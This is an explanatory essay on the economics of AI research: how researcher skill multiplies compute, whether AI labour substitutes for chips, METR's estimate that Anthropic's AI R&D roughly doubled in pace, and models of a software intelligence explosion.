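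This helps explain why Meta offered leading researchers so much money in 2025. If a team with a multiplier of 5 spends $1 billion on a training run, a rival with a multiplier of 1 would have to spend $5 billion to match it. Ho gives a salary of $350,000 a year for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate, a team of 200 costs $70 million a year, less than 2% of the extra $4 billion. Even at ten times that salary, the rival would save money by hiring those researchers if they brought the multiplier with them.

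High pay can also keep people from leaving, but it probably delays the spread of a team's methods more than it prevents it. Rivals can invent the same method independently, as Pilz and colleagues note, especially once an announcement like o1's has shown that it works. But Mertens and colleagues think the proprietary part of efficiency is large enough that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

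### Plenty for one team, or for all

If only one developer had ample compute, skill might not decide the race. With ten times its rival's compute, the less skilled team would lead by about 0.24 in log-odds, while the skilled team would lead by 1.34 with the same advantage. If the better-supplied team's budget keeps growing faster than its rival's, its lead in log-odds keeps growing too. Mertens and colleagues therefore doubt that any company could stay dominant without better access to compute.

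If every team had the same large compute budget but could still use more, the comparison of scales would apply directly. The skilled team would stay ahead until its rivals learned its methods, and customers would notice the difference mainly on long tasks or tasks with little room for error.

But if compute were so plentiful that more of it made no useful difference, a multiplier of 5 would matter very little, because a team that needed five times the compute could use it. Much of what now makes a team good, such as high utilisation or a more efficient optimiser, would save money without producing a better model.

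Skill would still matter only where it raises the level at which performance stops improving, as the precision fix did in the reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Better data and scoring rules that a model can't cheat might do the same. A team whose models stop improving at a lower level couldn't catch up by adding compute, but it could by copying the fix, and Khatri and colleagues have published theirs.

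## Can compute replace skilled researchers?

A team with a weaker recipe could also use its compute to find the better methods itself. It can run more experiments, and now that AI systems do some research, it can use inference compute to add research labour.

Suppose a recipe has 20 possible improvements, and one team's experiments succeed 5% of the time while another's succeed 1% of the time. After 100 experiments each, the first team has found about 5 improvements and the second about 1. After 10,000 each, both have found practically all 20, since the second team can catch up once the first has none left to find.

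The table assumes that each success is equally likely to be any of the 20, so some successes repeat earlier ones. The last column assumes that each improvement cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1.

| Experiments per team | Found at 5% | Found at 1% | Better team's compute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 18.4 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.01 |

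More experiments widen the better team's lead at first, and only close it once that team starts to run out of ideas.

If ideas don't run out, the two teams get 500 and 100 improvements from 10,000 experiments, and the gap keeps growing as they run more. Discoveries can also create new things to discover, as reasoning models did when they made RL recipes worth improving.

The weaker team may also lack the compute for the experiments. If a reliable test takes 1% of the compute of a final training run, 10,000 tests take as much as 100 final runs. Smaller tests use less compute, but they can miss improvements that help only at large scale, no matter how many a team runs.

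Useless ideas can also look good by chance. If 5% of them do, the weaker team's 10,000 experiments produce about 495 false successes and 100 real ones. Repeating the promising experiments removes most of the false successes, so compute can fix this problem too if the errors are random, but not if short runs consistently favour the wrong method.

### Chips and researchers as substitutes

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour and compute replace each other by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other.

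Suppose research labour and compute for experiments matter equally at the start, and AI systems then give a company 100 times as much research labour but no more compute. Under the formula, total research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, less than twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. A model that counts plain research compute gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much compute per researcher.

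Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. Because those models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

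The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one press report about how OpenAI split its compute in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so the estimate of −0.10 can reflect only changes in headcount. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

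The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with Whitfill, Wu and others, calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

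σ matters most for whether research could speed up without more chips. It matters less for which company is ahead, because a company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. A high σ would mainly help a team with excellent researchers and few chips.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation of this trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26%, but companies presumably hand over the easiest work first.

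OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities.

Choosing the questions and judging the results seem harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and people may be hard to please about their own questions, but they also know better than anyone what a good answer requires.

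The best outside evidence on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

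METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that share very uncertain. If the pace doubled and the 80% is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Compute still matters, though, because AI systems that do research run on inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI wrote in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Some of the progress that outsiders attribute to better methods therefore now comes from the compute that developers use to find those methods.

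METR's estimate has weaknesses. Infobae notes that the benchmark index behind it measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the argument.

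For now, AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

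### More activity than progress

Estimates of how much AI helps get smaller the closer they come to actual progress:

| What increased | Company | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI tokens used per researcher | OpenAI | 124 |
| Productivity, by employees' own estimate | Anthropic | About 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 |
| Experiments per researcher | OpenAI | 1.6 |
| Rate of improvement on benchmarks | Anthropic | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

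The figures cover different periods, so their exact ratios mean little. The two OpenAI figures come from the futurist Ramez Naam, who argues that AI research has strongly diminishing returns. The productivity figure comes from informal polls on Slack, which METR considered very weak evidence.

More code can also mean more verbose or less important code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

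AI can speed up some tasks greatly while speeding up the whole job only modestly. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole job goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only 2.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time goes to tasks that still need people, so more inference compute hardly helps.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds a model around this idea. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, extra copies of an AI can't make up for a missing human contribution. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Whitfill and Wu instead asked whether a shortage of research compute would hold progress back, and assumed an AI that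 could fully replace human researchers.

### Do better models speed up the search for the next ones?

If AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems, progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. People call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain the current pace of progress without more people or chips. They assume that research inputs and the efficiency of training methods have both been growing about threefold a year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For efficiency to triple again in a year with the same people and chips, those 7 points would have to make research about three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15% per point.

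They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents came out, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. At that rate, 7 points make research a bit less than twice as productive, so progress would slow if inputs stopped growing. They think the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The estimated 9% would then be enough.

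METR's finding that progress at Anthropic doubled doesn't show that the requirement has been met, because Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

An acceleration could also be temporary. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one part to almost nothing and can't improve the other, the run needs about half as much compute as before, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

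### A large number of AI researchers

Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He estimates that the feedback is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be, compared with more than half by their figures. He also doubts that running huge numbers of AI researchers in parallel would solve the problem.

Naam criticises models that assume large benefits from more researchers. In one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues that experiments with many agents show much weaker returns, with each doubling adding only a fixed amount or less.

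These assumptions imply very different leads for a company that can afford ten times as many agents as its rival:

| Effect of doubling the number of agents | Progress with ten times as many |
|---|---|
| 2.6 times the progress (Chan and colleagues) | 24 times |
| Twice the progress (Davidson and Eth) | 10 times |
| 1.15 times the progress (a power law with an exponent of 0.2) | 1.6 times |

The last row is one of Naam's illustrations of diminishing returns, and he thinks the real returns may be even weaker. If he is right, a company with more chips gets only a small advantage from running more agents, and the quality of each agent matters more.

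However, his evidence is about whether more agents can solve a harder problem, and he accepts that they can solve many separate problems faster. Much AI research consists of separate trials, like the 10,000 experiments in the example, and many ordinary agents could be very useful for that work. His argument is stronger for rare conceptual advances, such as the transformer. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used around 10,000 agents at once, but it doesn't settle the question because the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed.

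### Davidson on improvements that need scale

Scale-dependent improvements cast doubt on the optimistic models for another reason. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many of those models depend on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, because improvements then come fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.

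Davidson illustrates the difficulty with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If researchers discover the design when runs are small and measure its benefit after runs have grown, they credit the discovery with the full factor of 4. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would barely grow, so a new method would never get that extra benefit. Estimates of r based on past progress are therefore too high.

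He thinks the error is probably small, because companies are likely to compare each model with a recent one. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.3.

To remove the bias, the company should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Compute grew only threefold between the 2025 and 2026 models, so the new methods had little added scale to benefit from.

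But a small correction can change the answer if r is close to 1. If research inputs also tripled that year, and growth is measured in logarithms, r is 1.10 with a gain of 3.3 and 0.83 with a gain of 2.5. Davidson's numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence of the true value of r. He asks companies to publish the measurements needed to calculate it. Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods can be part of an argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

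### Whose lead grows?

At present, automation probably makes human judgement more valuable. AI systems are better at running experiments than at choosing them, so a researcher with good taste can now direct far more work. In the example, letting both teams run 1,000 experiments instead of 100 nearly doubled the better team's compute advantage, from 1.4 to 2.7. Companies with a lot of compute gain the most from this, but only if they have people who choose experiments well.

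If AI systems learn to choose experiments as well as the best researchers do, the advantage of having skilled researchers could disappear. Two teams that rented the same AI system would have about the same skill, and the team with more compute would usually win.

Rivals might not be able to rent the same AI researchers, though. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the company trained three of them between July and October. A rival with as many chips would have had to use weaker AI researchers or build its own.

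Anthropic also seems to think that knowing how to use AI for research is valuable. McCandlish gave the risk of "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" as one reason for the redactions. Anthropic would have little reason to withhold these details if rivals needed only chips and a good model.

How long such a head start lasts depends on the same dispute about diminishing returns. Suppose two companies have equal and constant inputs, including chips, and learn nothing from each other. If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, the company behind gradually closes the gap in efficiency because it still has easier improvements to find. If the feedback is strong enough, the leader pulls further ahead. The gap would close on the estimate of 9% per point against a requirement of 15%, but it would grow if methods improve tenfold a year.
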